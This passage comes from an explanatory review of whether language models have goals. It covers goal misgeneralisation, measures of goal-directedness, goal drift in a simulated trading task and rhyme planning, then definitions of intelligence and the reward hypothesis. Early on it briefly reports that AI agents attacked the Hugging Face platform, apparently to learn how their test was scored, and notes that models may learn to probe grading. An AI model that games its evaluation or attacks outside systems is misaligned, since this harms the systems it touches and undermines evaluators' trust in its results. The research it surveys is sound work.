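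The same researchers trained another agent to collect keys and open chests, with rewards only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every available key was a good policy. When keys became plentiful, the agent collected more than it could use. It seems to have learned to seek keys for their own sake.

Such gaps are harder to identify in language models, because people can't easily list everything that went together with reward during training. A model rewarded for passing tests might even learn to find out how the grading works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside evaluators, concluded that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed mainly motivated to understand how their test was scored, not to steal its answers.

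### Does a model use what it can do?

Measuring goals in language models is difficult partly because failure has at least two explanations. A model that builds a bad tower may not be trying very hard, or it may be trying as hard as it can and be bad at building towers. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and they designed a measure that separates these explanations:

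$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's result on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of choosing actions at random, and $R_{\text{full use}}$ is the result the model could get by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

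In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Suppose one block is 8 cm high and another 8.5 cm. Measuring each block once would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Measuring each one 16 times and taking the averages would reduce that to about 4%.

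To find out what a model could do, the researchers also gave it a task in which it only had to estimate one block's height. They recorded its errors, then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. With five blocks, a random choice gives an average tower of 15 cm, and a builder who knew every height would average 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulation shows that a certain model could average 17 cm, but its actual towers average 16.4 cm. Its score is

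$$\frac{16.4 - 15}{17 - 15} = 0.7$$

A weaker model whose errors limit it to 16.4 cm would score 1 for building towers of the same height.

In one of the other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, they also had to build the towers, while the software replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined building with measurement. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks.

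Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, scoring near 1 on some tasks. All eight models took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro once measured each block a single time, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The larger task involved a longer text, but the researchers found that length did not explain the decline.

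The models ranked fairly similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model and not only about the task. In a separate test, the tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks tended to rebuild more, although the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the simplest task, but they were still well below what it could have achieved. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

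A model with a low score may still have a goal. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which would reduce the number of measurements it takes. A person in a hurry might also measure each block only once. The study therefore tests how far a model pursues an assigned goal, and Everitt and colleagues say they don't assess any other goals the model may have.

The study also has no comparison with a model that has only been through pretraining. What it calls "base models" are ordinary chat models without additional software around them. The researchers also tried reasoning models but left them out because these models often made up the environment's responses. The study therefore provides little evidence about the kind of model that developers train most heavily with checked answers.

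### A grid, a goal and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like, and ran the model ten times on each.

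They counted how often the model's move was on a shortest path. This happened 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It happened every time on open grids, but only 66.6% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. One would expect this if the model was heading for the goal and not repeating a fixed preference for, say, moving right, and the CoinRun agent would have failed such a test.

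In a variation of the task, a door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key to open it. It succeeded every time, which shows that it could take a step that was useful only because it made a later one possible. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% versus 75.5%).

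Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The result resembles the earlier agent's habit of collecting too many keys, but the cause may be quite different. That agent was trained with rewards in settings where keys were useful, while GPT-OSS-20B could have learned the association from text about games alone. The experiment mostly tests an assigned goal. The key's effect on the model hints at a learned tendency, but without a base model for comparison, we can't tell which stage of training produced it.

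The researchers also asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given how it represented the grid. They trained a probe to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time or slightly more, and it usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. The researchers then used the probe's predictions to reconstruct each grid and computed the best moves on it. 82.5% of the model's moves were among these best moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

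This is some evidence that the model was heading for where it represented the goal as being, but it is weaker than it looks. Two of the four possible moves on a grid are often equally good, so a mistaken move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also matched about 87% of the model's moves overall, slightly more than the reconstructed map did.

Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal results, without using one predicted move to guess the next. Random guessing gets the first move right 25% of the time. The best version of the probe got it right 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model's internal results contain some information about several moves ahead,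 but the probe could recover only a small part of any plan the model had.

To check whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues changed its internal results directly. Changing them in a single layer at the positions they had probed did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. They consider the causal connection between the representations and the behaviour an open question. By contrast, when researchers changed the board represented inside Othello-GPT, the network's moves changed to match.

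### What happens when the text pulls the other way?

An agent that pursues an outcome should keep pursuing it when other considerations come up. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having language models manage investments in a simulated stock market. The prompt assigned a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news articles then encouraged the model to pursue another goal, such as making more profit, but never directly instructed it to switch.

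The models bought and sold stocks, so the researchers could measure drift from the trades without relying on what the models said about themselves. If a model invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies when nobody pressures it and 60% when people do, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition.

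All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the assigned goal was to reduce emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was to maximise profits and the pressure was to reduce emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most when the goal was profit. A firmer prompt, which called the assigned goal the model's "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift in every case.

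The difference between the two versions might mean that the models learned to prefer lower emissions, or that the emails about emissions were more persuasive than those about profits. Arike and colleagues say they can't tell which. They noticed that emails worked better when they appealed to the model's helpfulness, for instance by mentioning what pension funds needed, than when they bluntly demanded a change. This suggests that the models' training to be helpful sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt.

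In a harder test, the prompt told the models to make money first and then, once the fund had grown enough, to return to reducing emissions and sell the polluting companies. The longer a model spent making money, the worse it generally was at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. In 240 runs, with money-making phases of up to 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after switching. In the hardest conditions, however, it sometimes failed to sell a few that it already owned.

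The researchers then tested whether the models drifted because the instructions were too far back in the text. They replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and drift mostly fell sharply. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own earlier replies and actions with random strings. Drift was higher than with the repeated token, and it increased with the number of such examples. Arike and colleagues conclude that models increasingly copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

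If they are right, goal drift is partly an effect of imitation. Ordinary text is consistent, so a record of somebody buying oil companies 30 times usually continues with another such purchase. Ortega and colleagues' deluded model made a similar error when it treated its own choice of lever as evidence of what an expert would do. Some models may have drifted less because post-training with rewards had reduced the tendency to continue a pattern much more in them than in others, or because the larger models had learned from pretraining to give more weight to instructions. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because all four models had been through post-training. It only tests assigned goals, and Arike and colleagues leave goals acquired in pretraining or fine-tuning to future research.

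### Planning a rhyme without a reward

Researchers have compared base models with post-trained ones in studies of planning, where the outcome is a word rather than a change in the world. The best-known result comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey and others studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 as it completed a rhyming couplet (described in *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model could continue with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

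At the line break, before the model began the second line, the researchers found internal activity that seemed to represent the word "rabbit". When they suppressed it, the model more often ended the line with "habit" and also changed the words before it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted the word "green", the model ended the line with that instead of a rhyme. So the model had prepared a possible last word and chosen earlier words that suited it, rather than looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

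The prompt required a rhyme but didn't specify "rabbit", so the planned word was a small goal that the model adopted for one line. It isn't a stable learned goal, because the next couplet will have a different last word. Lindsey and others studied a few examples in one post-trained model and didn't compare it with its base model. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

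Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both base and instruction-tuned versions of nearly all of them. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of lines with one rhyme sound and lines with another. They then used the average difference to push the model from the first sound towards the second. Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed a line about a bird's wing with one that ended in "true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards words that end like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

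The changed words in the middle of the second line are better evidence of planning than the changed rhyme at its end. The last word of the first line already contains the sound that the model has to rhyme with. If the researchers alter what the model has stored about that word, the model could retrieve the wrong sound at the end of the second line and produce the wrong rhyme without having planned anything. That wouldn't explain why the earlier words changed as well.

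Maar and colleagues tested whether those words led towards the rhyme by giving the model only the second line, without its last word, and asking it to complete the line. Every model, including the base models, supplied a word with the intended sound more often than chance. The subject of the poem could explain part of this, since a line that follows one about the night may end in "light" anyway. Repeating the test on second lines that the researchers had pushed towards another sound helps to control for this, because the first line stays the same.

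Imitation alone can explain how a base model would learn to plan in this way. People who write couplets often have the last word in mind before they write the middle of the line, so predicting the middle well requires a guess about the end. Suppose that after the carrot line 60% of poets are heading for "rabbit" and 40% for "habit", and that after "His hunger was" the first group writes "like" half the time and the second only a tenth of the time. The best probability for "like" is

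$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

A model can get this right without being rewarded for finishing the rhyme, by representing both endings and how likely each one is. If researchers suppress "rabbit", the probability of "like" should fall to 0.1, and the line will tend to continue differently.

Other studies disagree about how widespread such planning is. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B on the poem task that Lindsey and others used. The model improvised its rhyme instead of planning it. On short programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. They concluded that instruction tuning refined planning that already existed in the base model.

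*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on couplets to see when information about the coming rhyme appears. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest models had clearly more of this information at the line break than later in the line, and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did not. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with only 1 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement may come from the methods, since Maar and colleagues intervened at either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better.

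All of these results concern a few words of text. They undermine the claim that a model trained on next-token prediction never chooses a word for the sake of a later one, but they don't show that a base model would keep trying to book a flight after the first airline turned it down.

### Did the goals come from imitation or from reward?

A post-trained model that scores 0.9 on Everitt and colleagues' measure might have learned to persist because persistent attempts earned rewards. Or it might have learned in pretraining how conscientious people work, and later training only made it behave more consistently like one of them. Neither that study nor the studies of the grid and the stock market can show which happened, because each tested only models that had been through both pretraining and post-training.

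Instruction tuning often combines imitation with rewards, so comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version may not isolate the effect of rewards. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhymed better than base models, but either imitation or rewards could have caused the improvement. The base models' performance is more informative because it shows what a model can do without itself being trained with rewards.

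A better experiment would start with three copies of one base model, preferably trained on text from before chatbots became common, so that it had imitated only people. Researchers would train the first copy to imitate records of another agent's successful work, reward the second for its own successes on the same tasks, and give the third no further training. They would then measure how well each copy could do the separate parts of a new task, and how much of that ability it used on the whole task. If the imitating copy used as much of its ability as the rewarded one, then a model would not need rewards of its own to acquire this kind of goal-directedness, though rewards might still explain how the agent it imitated acquired it.

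The untrained copy would be hard to test, because base models don't reliably follow instructions and a low score might only reflect confusion about the format. The researchers could instead have it continue a record of a careful worker measuring blocks and, in a separate run, a record of a careless one. If it scored higher with the careful worker than with the careless one, while the rewarded copy scored high with both, that would suggest that the reward had made the rewarded copy's pursuit of the goal depend less on the text. Everitt and colleagues' motivational prompts are a mild version of this test, but they used them only on a post-trained model.

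Even a high score in every condition would show only that the model pursues what somebody asked for. To identify a learned goal, researchers have to separate outcomes that occurred together in training, as Di Langosco and others did when they moved the coin. For a coding agent, they could use tasks in which a working program fails a faulty test and a useless program passes it. If the agent consistently chose the working program, that would be better evidence of a goal about the software than success on any number of tasks in which the working program also passed.

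## Which definitions of intelligence require a goal, and whose goal is it?

The conclusion that base models lack intelligence depends on two of Sutton's claims, that they have no goals and that intelligence requires goals. For the second, he relies on John McCarthy, who defines intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

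This definition has two natural readings. On the possession reading, an intelligent system has goals and is good at working out how to achieve them. On the ability reading, it is good at working out how to achieve goals, whoever sets them. A satnav has no goal until a driver enters a destination, so on the possession reading it has no intelligence until then. On the ability reading, entering a destination doesn't make it more intelligent, because it could already find the quickest route to any address.

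In his interview with Patel, Sutton moves from the ability reading to the possession reading within a few sentences. He says that something is intelligent if it can achieve goals, which fits the ability reading. Then he adds, "You have to have goals or you're just a behaving system", which fits only the possession reading. His conclusion depends on the possession reading, because under the ability reading a model with no goals of its own may still count as intelligent if it is good at achieving the goals people give it.

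Sutton could reply that a system must have a goal, at least temporarily, to achieve it. Once the driver enters an address, the satnav arguably has the goal of finding a route there, and a system that could never take on a goal would fail on either reading. This is reasonable, but it makes intelligence depend only on whether a system can take on assigned goals. Sutton has already granted that people can give a model the goal of finding a proof. A base model can also take on assigned goals to some extent, though unreliably, if the prompt describes somebody pursuing them.

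### What McCarthy seems to have meant

The rest of McCarthy's article fits the ability reading better. He describes planning programs that take facts about the world, facts about the situation and "a statement of a goal" as inputs, and then work out a strategy. He also describes MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. It did better than medical students and practising doctors, as long as its users kept to its limits. MYCIN represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, death or recovery, so it could hardly have shared the goal of the doctors who used it, which was to make patients recover.

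McCarthy's view of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, also counts against the possession reading. He thinks we should certainly call a machine intelligent if it can fool a knowledgeable observer, and he adds no requirement that it have goals. He also doesn't think intelligence is a yes-or-no matter, and would call some programs "somewhat intelligent" because they carry out some of its mechanisms and not others. Sutton's 2026 estimate that fluent language is up to a quarter of intelligence fits this view.

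Other definitions could support Sutton better. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects dozens of them. J. Drever wrote in 1952 that the lowest level of intelligence is present where an animal or person is dimly aware that its behaviour is relevant to an objective. J. S. Albus defined intelligence in 1991 as acting in ways that make success more likely, where success means reaching subgoals that serve the system's own ultimate goal. Others don't specify whose goal it is. Marvin Minsky's definition is "the ability to solve hard problems", and anyone can pose a problem. Some definitions mention no goal. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and Pei Wang defines it as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources.

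Asking what each definition of intelligence lets us measure or explain, and what part the goal plays in that, is more useful than citing a single definition. There are too many definitions for any one of them to settle whether intelligence requires a goal.

### Measuring intelligence across environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They allowed that an agent without an objective could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences.

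Legg and Hutter then had to decide how an agent would find out what its goal was. Building in one goal would make the agent inflexible. Explaining the goal in words works for people, but not well even for dogs and cats. So they gave the agent a reward, a number from 0 to 1 indicating how good its current situation is, much as trainers use treats to show an animal what they want.

Formally, an agent $\pi$ is any rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in return. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. An agent's universal intelligence is

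$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of all these environments and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

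Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A polynomial also produces these four numbers followed by 58, but an intelligent person wouldn't expect 58. An agent that generally expects simple patterns will do well on a measure that gives simple environments more weight.

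Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. The table shows the scores of four agents.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 (weight 0.5) | Reward in environment 2 (weight 0.25) | Reward in environment 3 (weight 0.125) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5125 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Random agent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2625 |
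| Skilled agent that avoids reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generalist narrowly beats the specialist, although the specialist does much better in the environment that has the most weight. If the specialist instead scored 0.9 in the most complex environment and 0.1 in the simplest, its overall score would be only 0.2125, lower than the random agent's. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, is a specialist of this kind. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that remembers which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it.

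The last row matters most for deciding whose goal counts. An agent might understand all three environments perfectly and use that knowledge to avoid every reward, as a brilliant chess player might set out to lose. It would pursue its own goal skillfully and still get the lowest possible score. The measure requires goals, but they are defined by the environments' rewards rather than by the agent.

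### The score of a base model

A fixed policy built from a base model also gets a score under Legg and Hutter's measure. Software would turn each observation and reward into text, have the model continue the record, and read an action from the continuation. The software and model together would count as an agent because Legg and Hutter place no limits on what happens inside one.

One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Suppose a base model has learned from records of people who guess one head 60% of the time and each of the other results 20% of the time. If it matches those frequencies, it can expect to win

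$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$$

dollars per round. Guessing at random would earn 0.33, and always guessing one head would earn 0.5. The model does better than chance because the people it copies do, whether or not it has the goal of winning.

Changes in a model's weights also have no special importance under this measure. An agent's rule takes the whole history as input, so from the outside, a program that updates its weights after every round is also a rule from histories to actions. The agent's score depends on how well it uses that history. If both coins were biased so that each came up heads 90% of the time, an agent that kept guessing one head would win an average of 0.18 dollars per round, while one that detected the bias and switched to two heads would win 0.81. A base model with frozen weights might infer the bias from the results in its context. Sutton's objection to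 frozen weights then becomes a testable prediction that such a model will adapt less well than one that keeps updating its weights.

Nobody can calculate the full score, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test difficult to build. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. If another language needed one more bit to describe the third environment in the table, that environment's weight would fall to 0.0625. The specialist would then score 0.506 and the generalist 0.4875, so their order would reverse. Legg and Hutter admit that such reversals can happen, but expect the effect to be small for very intelligent machines and reasonably simple languages.

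*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to how well a system makes decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. Different weights would change the scores but not where the goals come from.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Getting that score doesn't require wanting reward, because an enormous table that listed AIXI's choice for every possible history would get it too. Legg and Hutter explicitly say that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Their measure is therefore a mathematical version of the ability reading.

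### Is maximising reward enough to produce intelligence?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton also co-wrote, proposes that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. Legg and Hutter test an agent on many goals in many environments, whereas Silver and colleagues think that a single goal in one sufficiently rich environment could produce general intelligence.

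Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. So one goal requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence. They suggest that the choice of goal may often have little effect on whether intelligence develops, because many different rewards could lead to similar abilities. For example, an agent that got a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collected would benefit from understanding tides and persuading people to help, and might eventually found a company to collect pebbles.

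Their hypothesis is that the abilities will appear without separate rewards, because they help the agent get a simple reward in a complicated world. This avoids a trivial version of the claim, since a developer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for example by rewarding every grammatical sentence.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. The criticism is partly right. If only an agent with perception and planning can get much reward in an environment, then any agent that gets much reward there has both, almost by definition. The substantive claim is that agents that learn by trial and error will get that much reward in practice. Silver and colleagues call this a conjecture and offer no guarantee about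 how much experience an agent would need. As evidence they mention AlphaZero, Atari-playing agents and robots that learned to grip objects, but they admit that these worked in far narrower environments than the natural world. Course slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment, which seems fair.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argues that maximising reward can't explain many of the activities that Silver and colleagues discuss, including perception, language, social intelligence and imitation. He calls their approach a "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction of everything to profit. One might also accuse them of reviving behaviourism, which tried to explain behaviour, including language, by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a reinforcement learning agent can build up and use internal states. A squirrel,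 for example, can have a mental map of its hiding places, and their hypothesis explains why the map is useful.

This answers the charge that the theory leaves out what happens inside the agent, but not the complaint that an ability's usefulness explains too little. Knowing that a map helps a squirrel find food doesn't tell us how its brain represents places, or why it uses a map rather than a list of landmarks. Silver and colleagues accept that a reward explains why an ability arises and leave open how an agent might acquire it. Glukhov's objection therefore does more to weaken the claim that reward fully explains intelligence than the claim that pursuing reward could produce it.

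Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't establish that intelligence requires a goal, because reward could be sufficient without being necessary. Silver and colleagues come closest to arguing that reward is necessary when they say that prediction can't be enough by itself for "goal-oriented intelligence" because it gives no principle for choosing actions. Sutton later made the same point to Patel. But a defender of language models can accept it and still think that understanding a text or predicting the result of an experiment involves intelligence.

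They also object that imitation is limited. They grant that one could imagine all the abilities of human intelligence emerging from enough human data, but they doubt that a system trained this way could pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, or make discoveries that its data don't contain. For example, a huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. Even if they are right, a system that could do everything people have already done, and nothing else, would surely have a good deal of intelligence.

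### Can every goal be written as a reward?

In 2004, Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which states that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn readers not to confuse it with their own hypothesis, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one reward.

Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps a judge's commitment to both justice and mercy can't be expressed as a single numerical reward, but an agent that only wanted to avoid hunger would still become intelligent. It's also possible that every goal can be expressed as a reward, but agents that learn from rewards never learn more than a few narrow skills.

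*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes the question precise by treating a goal as preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Since actions can have uncertain results, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as an even chance of two histories. One policy serves the goal better than another if, from some point onwards, the histories it tends to produce are always preferred to the other's. Writing the goal as a reward means finding rewards that rank policies in the same order.

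Bowling and colleagues prove that this is possible, with a reward that depends only on the latest step, if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

1. **Completeness.** Of any two options, the goal either favours one or counts them as equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If it favours A over B and B over C, it favours A over C.
3. **Independence.** If it favours an apple over a banana, it also favours a coin toss for an apple or chocolate over the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
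4. **Continuity.** If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
5. **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that one can give each history a number, its utility, so that the goal always favours the option with the higher expected utility. A reward is then easy to define as the change in utility at each step, but calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for this memory. It lets the utility $u$ of a history with first step $t$ and remainder $h$ take the form

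$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is the factor in the fifth condition. This is the usual discounted total of rewards, except that the discount can differ from step to step.

### Goals that don't meet the conditions

Some goals fail only the fifth condition. For example, somebody might want one cup of tea and one cup of coffee, in either order. After tea she prefers coffee, so the formula requires $u(\text{coffee})$ to be greater than $u(\text{tea})$, but after coffee she prefers tea, which requires the reverse, so no $u$ fits both preferences. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) used examples of this kind to show that some tasks have no reward of the required form.

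The difficulty disappears if her second observation records what she drank first, because a reward can then go to the other drink. Bowling and colleagues cite later work that uses this solution, and they suggest a similar one for some goals that involve avoiding risk. Failing the fifth condition may therefore mean only that the agent's observations leave something out.

Goals that include a limit on an average are a more serious problem. Suppose a company wants its driverless taxi to carry as many passengers as possible while using no more than 50 units of energy a day on average.

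| Plan | Average passengers per day | Average energy per day | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| B | 14 | 60 | No |
| C | 8 | 30 | Yes |
| Even chance of A or C | 9 | 40 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 11 | 45 | Yes |

The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But it prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C, because both gambles are within the limit and the first carries more passengers. This violates independence, so no single reward can represent the company's goal. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same reversal and correctly conclude that such goals don't always fit their account of goals and purposes. But the company's goal is easy to understand, and it would be strange to say that the company doesn't have one.

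*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. A judge may be unable to rank a just sentence against a merciful one and yet not regard them as equally good, which violates completeness. A taxi company might refuse any additional chance of a fatal crash, however small, for a faster journey. Then no lottery between a fast, safe journey and a crash is exactly as good as a slow, safe journey, which violates continuity.

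Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably reply to the second example that people who say nothing justifies a risk to safety still drive to the shops, so their actual goals seem to allow some trade-off. This reply is less convincing about the judge, because having to choose a sentence doesn't show that she ranked the two. Researchers can also weaken the conditions. Bowling and colleagues mention theories that drop completeness, and others that drop continuity and use several rewards instead of one. But using several rewards that can't be combined means giving up the claim that a single number is always enough.

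*Three Dogmas* is only mildly critical of the reward hypothesis. It says that "dogma" is hardly the right name for an idea that has helped to organise the field, and mainly asks researchers to remember which goals they exclude when they use a reward.

Another objection is that real people don't choose rationally. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. Someone may have consistent preferences about her savings and still panic and sell her shares at the wrong moment. Their answer is right, but it doesn't cover the judge or the company, whose goals themselves violate the conditions. So the hypothesis is true of many goals but not of everything people ordinarily call a goal.

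### Whose goal does a reward express?

Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, where the preferences belong to the agent, from objective goals, where they belong to a designer. An agent with a subjective goal can work out the reward from what it observes. With an objective goal, the designer sends the agent a reward, which may depend on things the agent can't observe. The theorem has a version for each case, so writing a goal as a reward doesn't show whether the goal belongs to the system or to the person who built it.

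Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making part of a squirrel as the agent and treat its body as part of the environment. The squirrel's goal therefore comes partly from outside the agent, because the hunger its brain tries to reduce is a signal from the environment. If that doesn't stop the squirrel from having a goal, a language model should also be able to have one even though developers chose its reward.

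The reward hypothesis also supports Sutton's argument about language models less than it seems to. Sutton says that nothing makes one of a model's replies right, because the model has no reward. The hypothesis, as Bowling and colleagues state it, is that for any suitable goal there is a reward that ranks policies in the same way. This doesn't imply that a system can get a goal only by training on that reward. The network that copied AlphaZero's moves never received a reward for winning, yet anyone can compute one from the final position on the board. So someone can accept the reward hypothesis and still think that the copy aims to win.

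Bowling and colleagues suggest combining the hypothesis with McCarthy's definition. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal can be written as a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. They add in a footnote that it might also be necessary, because a system that could achieve every kind of goal would have to maximise reward "at least implicitly". Because the maximising can be implicit, this is a much weaker condition than a requirement to learn from rewards. A base model that reliably booked the flights people asked for would be implicitly maximising a reward for bookings, even if it had never received one.

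## Can there be intelligence without an objective?

McCarthy's definition and Legg and Hutter's measure both tie intelligence to achieving goals, though not necessarily the system's own. Other researchers define intelligence as the ability to learn efficiently, adapt or predict. Goals seem to play a smaller part in these definitions, but each still relies on some objective.

### Learning new skills efficiently

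The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. A fair comparison has to account for what each system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the test differs from that experience.

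Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a card game new to both. One wins 70% of its games after 50 rounds of practice, and the other needs 5,000 rounds to play as well. They end up equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

Chollet uses the length of computer programs to measure how far a test departs from the training. Let $T$ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and $S$ the shortest one that does well enough on the test. The generalisation difficulty is

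$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid T)}{H(S)}$$

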